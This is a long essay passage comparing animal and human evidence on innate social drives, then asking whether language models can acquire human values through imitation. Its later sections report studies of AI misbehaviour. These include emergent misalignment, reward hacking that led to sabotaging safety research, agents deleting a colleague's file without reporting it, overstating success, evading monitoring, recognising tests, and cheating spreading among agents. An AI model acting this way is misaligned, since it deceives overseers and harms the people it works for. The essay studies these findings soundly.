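Part of the difference may be how willing the animals are to pay attention to people. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, eight-week-old wolves struggled and bit more than dogs when someone held them, and took longer to make eye contact. But the wolves that completed the test followed a simple pointing gesture as well as the dogs did. The dogs did clearly better only at four months, with a harder gesture. Dogs also look at people more than wolves with the same upbringing do, though *Evidence for the communicative function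 of human-directed gazing* notes that in some tests this could be because wolves spend longer trying to solve the problem themselves.

It is less clear whether dogs bond with one person better than wolves do. Researchers usually study this with the Strange Situation, a test Mary Ainsworth developed for human infants. A caregiver and a stranger take turns entering and leaving a room, and observers record whether the infant treats them differently. József Topál and colleagues gave the test to 16-week-old wolves and dogs in 2005. According to *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*, each wolf grew up in its own foster parent's home. Yet only the dogs treated their caregiver differently from the stranger.

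Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues got a different result in *Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation for human–dog attachment* (2022). They raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies by the same routine from ten days old, with people present day and night for the first two months. At 23 weeks, both species greeted their caregiver more warmly than a stranger, sought more contact with her and explored more when she was there. The wolves paced for much of the test, but less when she returned. They crouched only when the stranger was in the room. The dogs showed no measurable fear of the stranger.

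Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023) objected that the animals knew the test room, although the test depends on the mild stress of a strange place. They also pointed out that one woman served as the caregiver for every animal, although a team had raised them, and that the 12 dogs came from only two litters. Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2023) replied that the wolves' pacing showed they were stressed enough for the test. They also identified a serious confound in Topál's earlier study, whose wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before their test, while the dogs still lived with their caregivers.

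The most damaging objection is that a wolf afraid of strangers will prefer almost any familiar person, so it may seem attached when it is only frightened. Gácsi and colleagues think the wolves' fear may reflect poor socialisation, but Hansen Wheat and colleagues reply that hand-reared wolves generally don't extend their trust to strangers. The same problem affects *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* (Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues, 2020). The wolves in that study were more distressed when their handler left than when an unfamiliar person did, but the handler's departure also left them alone with the unfamiliar person. A better test would give wolves a choice between two familiar people, only one of whom had raised them.

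The more secure finding is that dogs are friendlier than wolves to people they have never met. This could come from a fairly small inherited change, such as weaker fear of strangers or a stronger reward for approaching them. Domestication doesn't affect every species in the same way. Gábor, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2024), in *Domestication and exposure to human social stimuli are not sufficient to trigger attachment to humans*, gave the Strange Situation test to young pigs and dogs kept as companion animals. Only the dogs treated their owner and a stranger differently on the measures of attachment.

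### A chimpanzee in a human family

In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old at the start. They dressed, fed and comforted the two in the same way. For a while Gua was better than Donald at obeying spoken requests and using a spoon. She became strongly attached to Winthrop and offered kisses after a scolding. But she never learned to say a word, despite training, while Donald began to copy her food calls.

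The experiment shows that a human home does not turn a chimpanzee into a child, but it provides little evidence about values. It involved only one chimpanzee and ended when Donald was 19 months old, before he could have had much idea of justice himself. It also doesn't help us choose between the theories, because the Kelloggs removed much of the difference in surroundings but could not change the difference in brain size, which also matters on Pope and Turner's account.

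### Voles and deer mice

Comparing closely related species reduces this problem. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles are mostly solitary and mate with several partners. Male prairie voles have more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, a forebrain area involved in reward, than male meadow voles do. In 2004, Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to carry the gene for this receptor into the ventral pallidum of adult male meadow voles. After living with a female, each male could huddle with her or with an unfamiliar female. The treated males showed a much stronger preference for their partner than did males given a different gene or given the receptor gene outside the ventral pallidum.

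The treated and untreated males belonged to the same species and had ordinary upbringings, so the extra receptors must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that a small biological change can affect whom an animal wants to be with, but meadow voles must already have had the rest of the machinery for forming a preference. The ventral pallidum lies outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the added receptors may have changed how the brain connects reward with a particular partner, not where the reward comes from. Sabine Fink and colleagues (2006) later found that the stretch of DNA credited with making prairie voles monogamous is also present in many promiscuous vole species, so one gene doesn't explain how monogamy evolved.

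Oxytocin, a related hormone, had seemed just as important, because drugs that block its receptor can prevent prairie voles from forming pairs. But Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors, and these voles still formed pair bonds, and the females could give birth and nurse their young. A brain that develops without the receptor may compensate in ways that an adult brain that suddenly loses it can't. Annaliese Beery's laboratory reported in 2025 that females without the receptor took up to a week to develop a preference for a same-sex companion, which normally takes about a day. The receptor thus seems to affect how readily voles form friendships.

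The best-controlled comparison is of parenting in two species of North American mice. Oldfield mice are monogamous and both parents care for the young, whereas deer mice are promiscuous and the fathers do little. Andres Bendesky and colleagues (2017) swapped pups between the species. When the pups became parents, they cared for their young like their own species, not like the parents who had raised them. This result doesn't exclude the influence of the womb, but it does show that these mice don't learn how much to care for pups from the care they receive.

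Bendesky and colleagues crossed deer mice with oldfield mice for two generations, which shuffled their genes, and looked for stretches of DNA linked to how much parental care the mice gave. They found 12, eight of which had different effects in males and females. Some affected several kinds of care, and others mainly affected one, such as building a nest. One stretch linked to nest-building contains the vasopressin gene, which is more active in the hypothalamus of deer mice than in that of oldfield mice. Giving vasopressin to oldfield mice made them build less but didn't reduce their other parental behaviour.

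This fits Byrnes's picture of many separate inherited controls, though some of them are, unexpectedly, outside the brain. In 2024, Natalie Niepoth and colleagues reported that oldfield mice have a type of cell in their adrenal glands that deer mice lack. The cell makes a hormone that promotes parental behaviour. The difference in parenting between the species therefore comes partly from the adrenal glands, and comparing only their brain circuits would miss this cause.

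### People who are unusually sociable

Williams syndrome gives researchers a partial equivalent in humans. People with the syndrome are missing about 25 to 30 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. They usually have some intellectual disability, and many approach strangers as if they were friends. Other people have an extra copy of the same stretch of DNA, which doctors have linked to autism. In *The sociability spectrum*, López-Tobón, Trattaro and Testa (2020) describe these conditions as the only known pair in which losing and gaining the same DNA reliably have opposite effects on sociability.

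Families don't choose which child has the deletion that causes Williams syndrome, so upbringing is unlikely to explain why people with the syndrome are so sociable. But a baby who smiles at everyone also receives more smiles, so the child's experience soon differs from that of a sibling in the same home. Although they are sociable, many people with the syndrome are anxious and find it hard to keep friends. They may approach strangers because they want company more than others do, because they see less danger, or because they find it harder to hold back.

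Experiments on mice suggest that the cause may lie outside the reward circuits. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2019) deleted *Gtf2i*, one of the missing genes, only from excitatory neurons in the forebrain, most of which are in the cortex and hippocampus. The mice became unusually sociable and had less myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. A drug that promotes myelin restored normal social behaviour. A genetic change in what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem can therefore alter sociability, perhaps by changing how the cortex responds to signals from the regions below it.

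The same DNA may have helped to make dogs friendly. According to *Dog10K*, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues found variants in and around *GTF2I* and a neighbouring gene that may contribute to behavioural differences between dogs and wolves. They tested the behaviour of only 18 dogs and 10 wolves, a small sample for linking genes to behaviour. *WBSCR Locus* discusses another gene in the region, *GALNT17*, as a possible influence on mammals' social behaviour.

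### Callousness in twins and adopted children

Twins provide evidence about people without a rare deletion. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any greater similarity between identical twins should come from their genes.

Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used this method on about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Teachers rated how callous each child was, including whether the child seemed to feel guilt or care about others' feelings. Among the most callous children, genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference from the average child, and growing up in the same home had no detectable effect. These ratings may overstate the effect of genes if teachers confuse identical twins or expect them to behave alike.

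Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, even though they had had little or no contact with these mothers. Conditions during pregnancy could explain some of this difference. But upbringing also mattered, because the inherited risk had no detectable effect when the adoptive mother gave the child a lot of praise and encouragement.

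Both studies suggest that people differ at birth in something that affects how much they come to care about others. Byrnes can explain this by differences in the strength of the drives behind sympathy. However, callous children also tend to be less sensitive to punishment and less responsive to frightened faces, so the inherited difference might instead be in general learning or perception. The adoption study counts against the view that inheritance alone fixes these motives, but it is consistent with Byrnes's view that a drive's effects depend on what a child experiences.

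### Miller's objection to shard theory

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that evidence of this kind contradicts shard theory. He relied on heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

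heritability = 2(r₁ − r₂)

effect of a shared home = 2r₂ − r₁

Suppose that scores on a test of political attitudes correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, and the effect of a shared home is 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05. Measurement error and experiences that twins don't share account for the remaining 0.55.

Miller cited a 2015 review of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49 and usually little effect of the shared home. He put the heritability of political values at about 0.4, and said that moral intuitions, sensitivity to injustice and religiosity are also heritable. He took shard theory to mean that everyone is born with the same few crude rewards and that upbringing shapes their values from there. If so, heritability should fall as children gain experience,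 but it often rises. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood, and one study found a similar trend in children's kindness to others between the ages of two and seven. Miller added that genes also influence the wiring of the cortex, which shard theorists describe as mostly random at birth.

Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, not how much, and that he would have guessed a heritability of around 0.5. Turner had already made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution can hardly have built in mathematics. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain areas learn or how their neurons first connect. These replies answer the objection that shard theory can't accommodate genetic influence, but they also mean that twin studies can provide little evidence against the theory.

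Byrnes finds twin studies convincing and wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but whose sheltered childhood never exposes her to any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find the views that suit her. He also isn't troubled by genetic effects on the wiring of the cortex, since a cortex that learns from scratch can still have an inherited layout.

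Twin studies find that a shared home has a small effect on values, but the families in a study usually belong to the same culture, so the study can't measure what that culture contributes to everyone's values. In the discussion of Miller's essay, *The Heritability of Human Values*, one reader objected that heritability can't support the conclusions Miller drew from it. The reader couldn't name a better measure when Miller asked for one, but the objection is still right, because heritability can be unsuitable even if no better measure is available.

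### Why heritability can't locate the cause

If every human inherited the same circuit for compassion, the circuit would contribute nothing to heritability, because it would cause no differences between people. A motive that depends entirely on genes can therefore have zero heritability. Even a heritability above zero doesn't show what the genes do.

This invented example uses the update rule for Q from the earlier food-sharing example. In each of three populations, a gene has two versions, and children learn from a friend's smiles to value the friend's company. Except where the table gives a different value, a smile brings a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the child recognises every smile. An unrecognised smile brings no reward, so the values in the bottom row are averages.

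| What the gene changes | Its two versions | Value of the friend's company after 3 smiles | After 20 smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a smile | 1 or 0.5 | 0.88 or 0.44 | 1.00 or 0.50 |
| Learning rate | 0.5 or 0.175 | 0.88 or 0.44 | 1.00 or 0.98 |
| Share of smiles the cortex recognises | all or half | 0.88 or 0.44 | 1.00 or 0.50 |

After three smiles, the average difference between the two versions of the gene is the same in every population, so researchers couldn't use a twin study to tell the populations apart. By 20 smiles, the difference has almost disappeared in the population where the gene affects only the learning rate. Heritability that rises with age is therefore some evidence against learning rates as the whole explanation, at least in a model this simple. But however much experience the children have, researchers couldn't tell a weaker reward from a cortex that misses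 half the smiles without measuring what the children notice and how their brains respond to it.

The twin method also counts indirect effects as genetic. Suppose a gene makes children more outgoing, outgoing children make more friends, and having friends teaches them to value loyalty. Valuing loyalty will then be heritable even though the children learned it in the way shard theory describes. Miller's evidence does rule out the idea that people in one culture differ in their values only because their parents raised them differently. It can't show whether replacing the human reward function with something else would matter, since everyone in these studies has a human one.

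### Children who grew up without normal care

Researchers can also study the reverse case, in which children have an ordinary human inheritance but a very abnormal upbringing. Large numbers of children grew up this way in Romanian orphanages under Nicolae Ceaușescu and for some years after his fall. Infants spent most of the day in cots, and carers who worked in shifts had little time to hold them or respond when they cried.

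The strongest evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah. Starting in 2001, they randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children aged 6 to 31 months to either new foster families or usual care, which generally meant staying in the institution. At three and a half years old, 18% of the children in usual care were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 49% of the foster children and 65% of local children who had never lived in an institution. Because the assignment was random, differences in genes or early health are unlikely to explain the gap between the foster and usual-care groups.

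The effects extended to concern for others. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) found that at about age 12, children with a history of institutional care were more callous on average than other children. Foster care reduced callousness in boys but not in girls. Care therefore affected a trait that seems highly heritable among British twins. These findings are compatible because heritability depends on how much upbringing varies within the population studied, and few of the British twins can have experienced anything like an orphanage.

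Many of these children were also indiscriminately friendly and would walk off with a stranger. This can look like Williams syndrome, but that comes from missing genes rather than a lack of care, so we can't infer an inherited drive from the behaviour alone. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed Romanian children adopted by British families. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Those who had spent longer there had higher rates of overfriendliness, autistic traits and inattention into early adulthood, though about a fifth of them had no such problems at any age.

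Shard theory, Heyes's account and Byrnes's theory all predict that children need responsive people to learn from. In Byrnes's theory, for example, a reward for a friend's happiness can teach a child little if the child has nobody to befriend. The findings count only against the stronger idea that inherited drives produce human values by themselves.

The orphanages deprived children of more than social experience. The children were often malnourished and had little to look at or play with, and brain scans of those who remained in institutions showed less white matter. Deprivation may also have altered the systems that evaluate what happens to a child. Katie McLaughlin and colleagues (2015) found that 12-year-olds in the usual-care group had weak hormonal responses to stress, while children who had moved to foster families before the age of two responded much more normally. The hypothalamus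 helps control these responses, so an inherited steering subsystem may itself need ordinary care to develop normally.

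## Whether imitating human behaviour can replace human reward circuits

The children in the Romanian orphanages had human reward circuits but too little human company. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, are almost the reverse case. They learn from the writing of an enormous number of people but have no hypothalamus, body or parents. Yet assistants built from these models, such as Anthropic's Claude, usually decline to help people hurt others, and they answer a grieving user much as a kind person would. Perhaps human values don't require human reward circuits.

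### The case that text is enough

What people write depends on what they care about. They complain about unfair bosses, console widowed friends and argue over who deserves a medal. According to Byrnes's own theory, inherited drives underlie this behaviour, so human text records what those drives produce. A model can't predict the next line of a condolence letter very well without capturing what its writer cares about. A developer can then have the model write such letters itself, and it will act as a caring person would, even though nothing inside it computes a reward for a friend's relief.

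This doesn't contradict the original argument, which was about the human learning process running with a different reward function. Language models learn differently, and they still depend on human drives indirectly, because people with other drives would have written different text. But the models cast doubt on a practical conclusion that many people would draw from the argument, that a machine can't come to share human values unless someone builds human-like drives into it.

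*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives the fullest account of how text could supply values. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large collection of books, web pages and conversations. In one example from the paper, Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It learns to simulate many such characters, or personas. In the second stage, post-training, developers reinforce some replies and discourage others. Marks and colleagues think this mainly selects and refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

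Jan Betley and colleagues reported an odd result in 2025. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though nobody had trained them to do that. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly plants security holes is probably not a nice person, so the training changed the model's idea of what the Assistant is like.

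Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose that the model starts with a 95% chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 5% chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer plants a security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious becomes

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

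Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, and either programmer would supply it 90% of the time. We can no longer use the example to tell them apart, so the chance stays at 5%. This matches experiments in which researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, and the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues still think the claim that all post-training is a weighing of evidence is too strong.

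Miles Wang and colleagues looked inside one of OpenAI's models and found a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour. The pattern also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas and that existed before post-training. These findings suggest that post-training draws on characters the model already had. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may be skewed, because patterns left over from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

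Anthropic goes further in its own summary, saying that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. But human-like behaviour isn't necessarily good. Human text records cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and a model that predicts it well can play a swindler as readily as a nurse. Pretraining therefore supplies an understanding of human values, but something else has to determine which of them the model acts on. In Byrnes's theory, innate drives determine this for people. For a language model it depends on the developers' choices, including how good those choices are.

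The Assistant persona may not explain everything such a system does. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from the network being a neutral simulator with no aims of its own to it having alien aims and playing the Assistant as a role. In one test, a Claude model had to continue a user's message announcing a coin flip. Heads meant the Assistant would get a pleasant probability problem, and tails meant it would be asked to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences seem to affect more than what the Assistant itself says.

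### Why Byrnes thinks the benefit will fade

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes grants that language models behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, and attributes this to their imitation of people. But he thinks we can learn little about brains from this, because no animal imitates the way these models do.

A language model can copy people before it is trained with rewards, because a developer can simply have it output the next word it predicts. In a brain, predicting what a friend will say involves expected sounds, whereas speaking involves commands to the larynx, and nothing automatically converts one into the other. A young songbird, for example, needs error signals to learn to sing a song it has already memorised. So even when an animal copies another, some internal signal has to make the copy worth producing.

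Byrnes's larger argument is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that would far surpass people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how any system can do things that random actions would almost never achieve, such as founding a company or inventing a science. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation of skilled humans. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that will achieve its goals, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do.

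He argues that systems of the second kind are ruthless by default because they look for whatever scores well. A reward for making someone happy also rewards drugging them, and a penalty for lying that arrives only when somebody notices teaches the system to avoid getting caught. Programmers who worked on such systems in the 2010s saw many small examples of this. He thinks humans are an exception because evolution gave them social drives.

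Byrnes then presents a dilemma. If language models keep getting nearly all their ability from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another route. If developers do find a way to take language models far beyond human data, he thinks they could do it only by relying on consequentialism, which would make the models ruthless.

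Byrnes illustrates the limit by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they would invent new sciences, as humans did without outside help. He thinks today's models could not. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. A selection process good enough to work for centuries would have to test ideas by their consequences, and over time it would dilute the influence of pretraining.

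The best objection came from a reader: humans are the only known example of such progress, and they are not ruthless. If a model can imitate a person with social instincts, it might also use those imitated instincts when deciding which ideas to pursue. Byrnes answered that models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a subject, but have not learned the general process by which a person gets from one to the other. This answer concerns what models are able to do, and doesn't explain why a model that did learn the process would have to lose its imitated values in doing so.

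### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 shows

Byrnes made this argument in February 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and announced the next day that it was valid. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof covers the generalised hypothesis, which is a stronger statement.

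Among other successes, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had doubted that language models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics. He argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that if they were, their speed would already have produced many more results, and something like the increase he described came within two months.

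Byrnes's premise is false if going beyond human data means solving problems that nobody had solved. The reply that the ideas must already have been in the training data would be unreasonable. Williams quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between distant areas. Tao had guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

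A narrower version of the premise still holds, because people had a large part in this work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) makes a similar point about a related fluid-flow result, noting that one of its discoverers gave considerable credit to two mathematicians' earlier ideas. Mathematicians are also still reading a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Finally, the AI results cover only a few months of mathematics, whereas models in the sealed box would have to choose their own problems for centuries.

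Mathematics is also unusual in having proof checkers, which solve the difficulty Byrnes raised about deciding which ideas to keep by rejecting every invalid step. There is no such checker for a new theory of history or a wedding plan. Williams says the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

It is harder to say whether imitation or reinforcement supplied the ability, because developers have disclosed too little. After the October release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had said nothing about the model's architecture, failure rate or training. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slopˮ. No mathematician writes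 like that, which suggests that the model relied heavily on search and checking, but this is weak evidence because formal proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones.

If imitation supplied most of the models' ability, then Byrnes was wrong about how far imitation can go, and a model might become extremely capable while keeping the values it absorbed from text. If reinforcement supplied it, the models are now on the other side of his dilemma, where he expects ruthlessness. His conclusion could therefore still be right even though the premise failed. But it can be tested sooner, because he can no longer say that the dangerous systems will be of some other kind. When he considered whether the kindness of language models would last as they grew more powerful, he answered "Beats me", explaining that he didn't expect them to get that far. That is now a much weaker reason for leaving the question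 open.

### Whether reward training wears away imitated values

Imitated values resemble the inborn estimates that Singh and colleagues discussed, which learning eventually erases if rewards don't support them. Suppose a model begins post-training with an estimate of 1 for honest work and 0 for cheating, both from imitation. Its tasks are hard, so honest work passes the automatic check and earns a reward of 1 only 40% of the time. The table shows the average estimates under the simple update rule with a learning rate of 0.1. In one version the check never detects cheating, and in the other it detects 70% of cheating attempts, which then earn 0.

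| Attempts of each kind | Honest work | Cheating that the check never notices | Cheating that the check catches 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

With the blind check, cheating overtakes honesty by the tenth attempt. With the better check it never does, however long training continues, because cheating settles at 0.30 and honest work at 0.40. So more reinforcement brings the model's habits into line with what the training environment rewards, and doesn't by itself make the model cheat. A model that never tried cheating would stay honest in either environment, just as learner A went on sharing until it happened to keep its food.

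Unlike this model, real models carry what they learn in one situation over to others. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or getting a high score by tricking the scoring process instead of doing the task. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined bad actors. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that scores on every test of misaligned behaviour rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, and that it also sabotaged safety research.

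Ordinary reward training, with some hints, was enough to undo the model's good behaviour, which is evidence against the view that pretraining makes such behaviour secure. But the change doesn't look like the slow dilution that Byrnes describes, because the environments rewarded passing tests, and helping an imaginary criminal does nothing to pass them. The persona account explains the wider misbehaviour more easily. A model that keeps cheating has evidence that it is playing a cheat, and human text contains plenty of information about how such characters behave. The model was still using concepts it had learned by imitation, but to play a worse character. The Decoder also reported that strict instructions not to hack made the models more likely to sabotage and lie. This fits the persona account too, because cheating against orders is evidence of a worse character than cheating with permission.

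Other work comes closer to Byrnes's prediction. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research studied what they call reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that instead of on what its designers intended. They found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and that partly trained versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly throughout its training. It would differ from an honest model only where it believed that the grader would reward something other than the intended behaviour, or wasn't checking.

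### Cheating rates that fit neither simple story

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often different AI agents cheat. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs and deleting files. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with the highest rate from Faisal's report:

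| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A rate of 62.8% is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation is enough to give models decent values. The models all learned from broadly similar human text, so they should all be fairly honest, and most people probably wouldn't delete a colleague's files and keep quiet about it. The results also don't fit the idea that reinforcement steadily replaces imitated values with ruthlessness. The most advanced models have probably had the most reinforcement, so they should cheat most, but GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and cheated least. Rates also vary nearly eightfold among Google's three models in the table.

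We would expect this spread if the content of post-training mattered more than its amount, as it does in the table of honest and dishonest attempts. A developer that fixes the environments that reward cheating will get a different model from one that doesn't. Anthropic says that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove such environments, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because developers don't publish enough about their training to check it. Less capable models may also cheat more because they can't do the task honestly.

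Byrnes could accept the low rates without changing his mind. He predicts that penalties for misbehaviour will teach a system to avoid getting caught, and a system that had learned this well would score close to zero on a test it recognised. This is a real possibility, since Apollo Research found in 2025 that one Claude model could often tell when it was in an alignment test. But if a high rate counts as ruthlessness and a low rate as concealment, the rates can't test his theory. To test it, someone would have to look for cheating where the model had no reason to expect a test.

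### Familiar cases and new pressures

Someone who returns a lost wallet in ordinary circumstances is acting on honesty, but we learn more about how firmly she holds to it if her rent is due and everyone she knows keeps what they find. Most evidence that language models share human values comes from ordinary circumstances. The models give kind advice in situations that human writers have described many times and that developers have trained them for.

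AI agents behave fairly well in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Most users would rarely see such behaviour at these rates, but an employer would not keep a worker who did this in one job out of fifty.

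Models behave worse in harder tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute has found cheating in all its tests of capability. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as agents in high-stakes scenarios. Those scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so they show that models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they do.

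Experiments on groups of agents provide the clearest contrast between the two kinds of case. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours.

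These agents may still have had human-like values, because people also cheat more readily when their colleagues get away with it, and a good imitation of people should include this weakness. Vaid's experiments had no human volunteers, so we can't tell whether 94% is much worse than a human team would manage. The result does show that an agent's behaviour when working alone is a poor guide to how honest it will be in a group.

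People and language models also differ in what happens after they copy others' cheating. On Byrnes's account, a person who cheats with the rest of the office still has the drives that made honesty appealing, and imagining an admired friend's disapproval may bring the old value back. A language model normally receives no reward signal while in use. If its teammates' example is no longer in its context, it should return to the behaviour it learned in training, because the example changed only the context. But if a developer trains it on the work it did while cheating, the change could become permanent, and no inherited circuit would counteract it.

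Developers could test the two sides' predictions by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning, in environments where cheating never helps. They would then place all the copies in unfamiliar situations where cheating would help and seem safe. If Byrnes is right about dilution, the copies with the most reinforcement learning should cheat most. If training mainly selects a character, and the environments consistently select an honest one, the extra training should make little difference.

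## Whether the circuits can be recovered and reused

A language model has no innate drives to rely on when its training starts to reward cheating. A developer who wanted to give an artificial learner some human drives could infer them from what people do, read the circuits in brain tissue, or copy a whole brain without explaining its circuits.

### How large the design can be

Anything people inherit through their DNA has to fit into the genome, which has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it can carry at most two bits:

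3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 million bytes

One copy of the human genome holds under 800 megabytes of information, and that covers the whole body. People have two copies, but they are so alike that the second adds little. The part that specifies rewards must be much smaller than the total, so an engineer who knew the design could store it easily.

Knowing the size of the design doesn't help much with understanding it. The genome is more like a program that cells run as a body grows than a list of drives, and short programs can be very hard to understand. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of squares, fit into a few sentences, yet there is no general way to tell what a starting pattern will eventually do except to run it. The figure of 775 million bytes also leaves out what is needed to run the genome's program, beginning with the contents of the egg.

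Biologists have had a complete human genome sequence since 2022, but they still can't identify the part that makes a friend's smile rewarding. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests linking genes to rewards through large genetic studies of many reward-related behaviours. These studies would probably have to include other species, since studies of people alone would miss any gene that is the same in everyone.

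### Why behaviour doesn't single out one reward function

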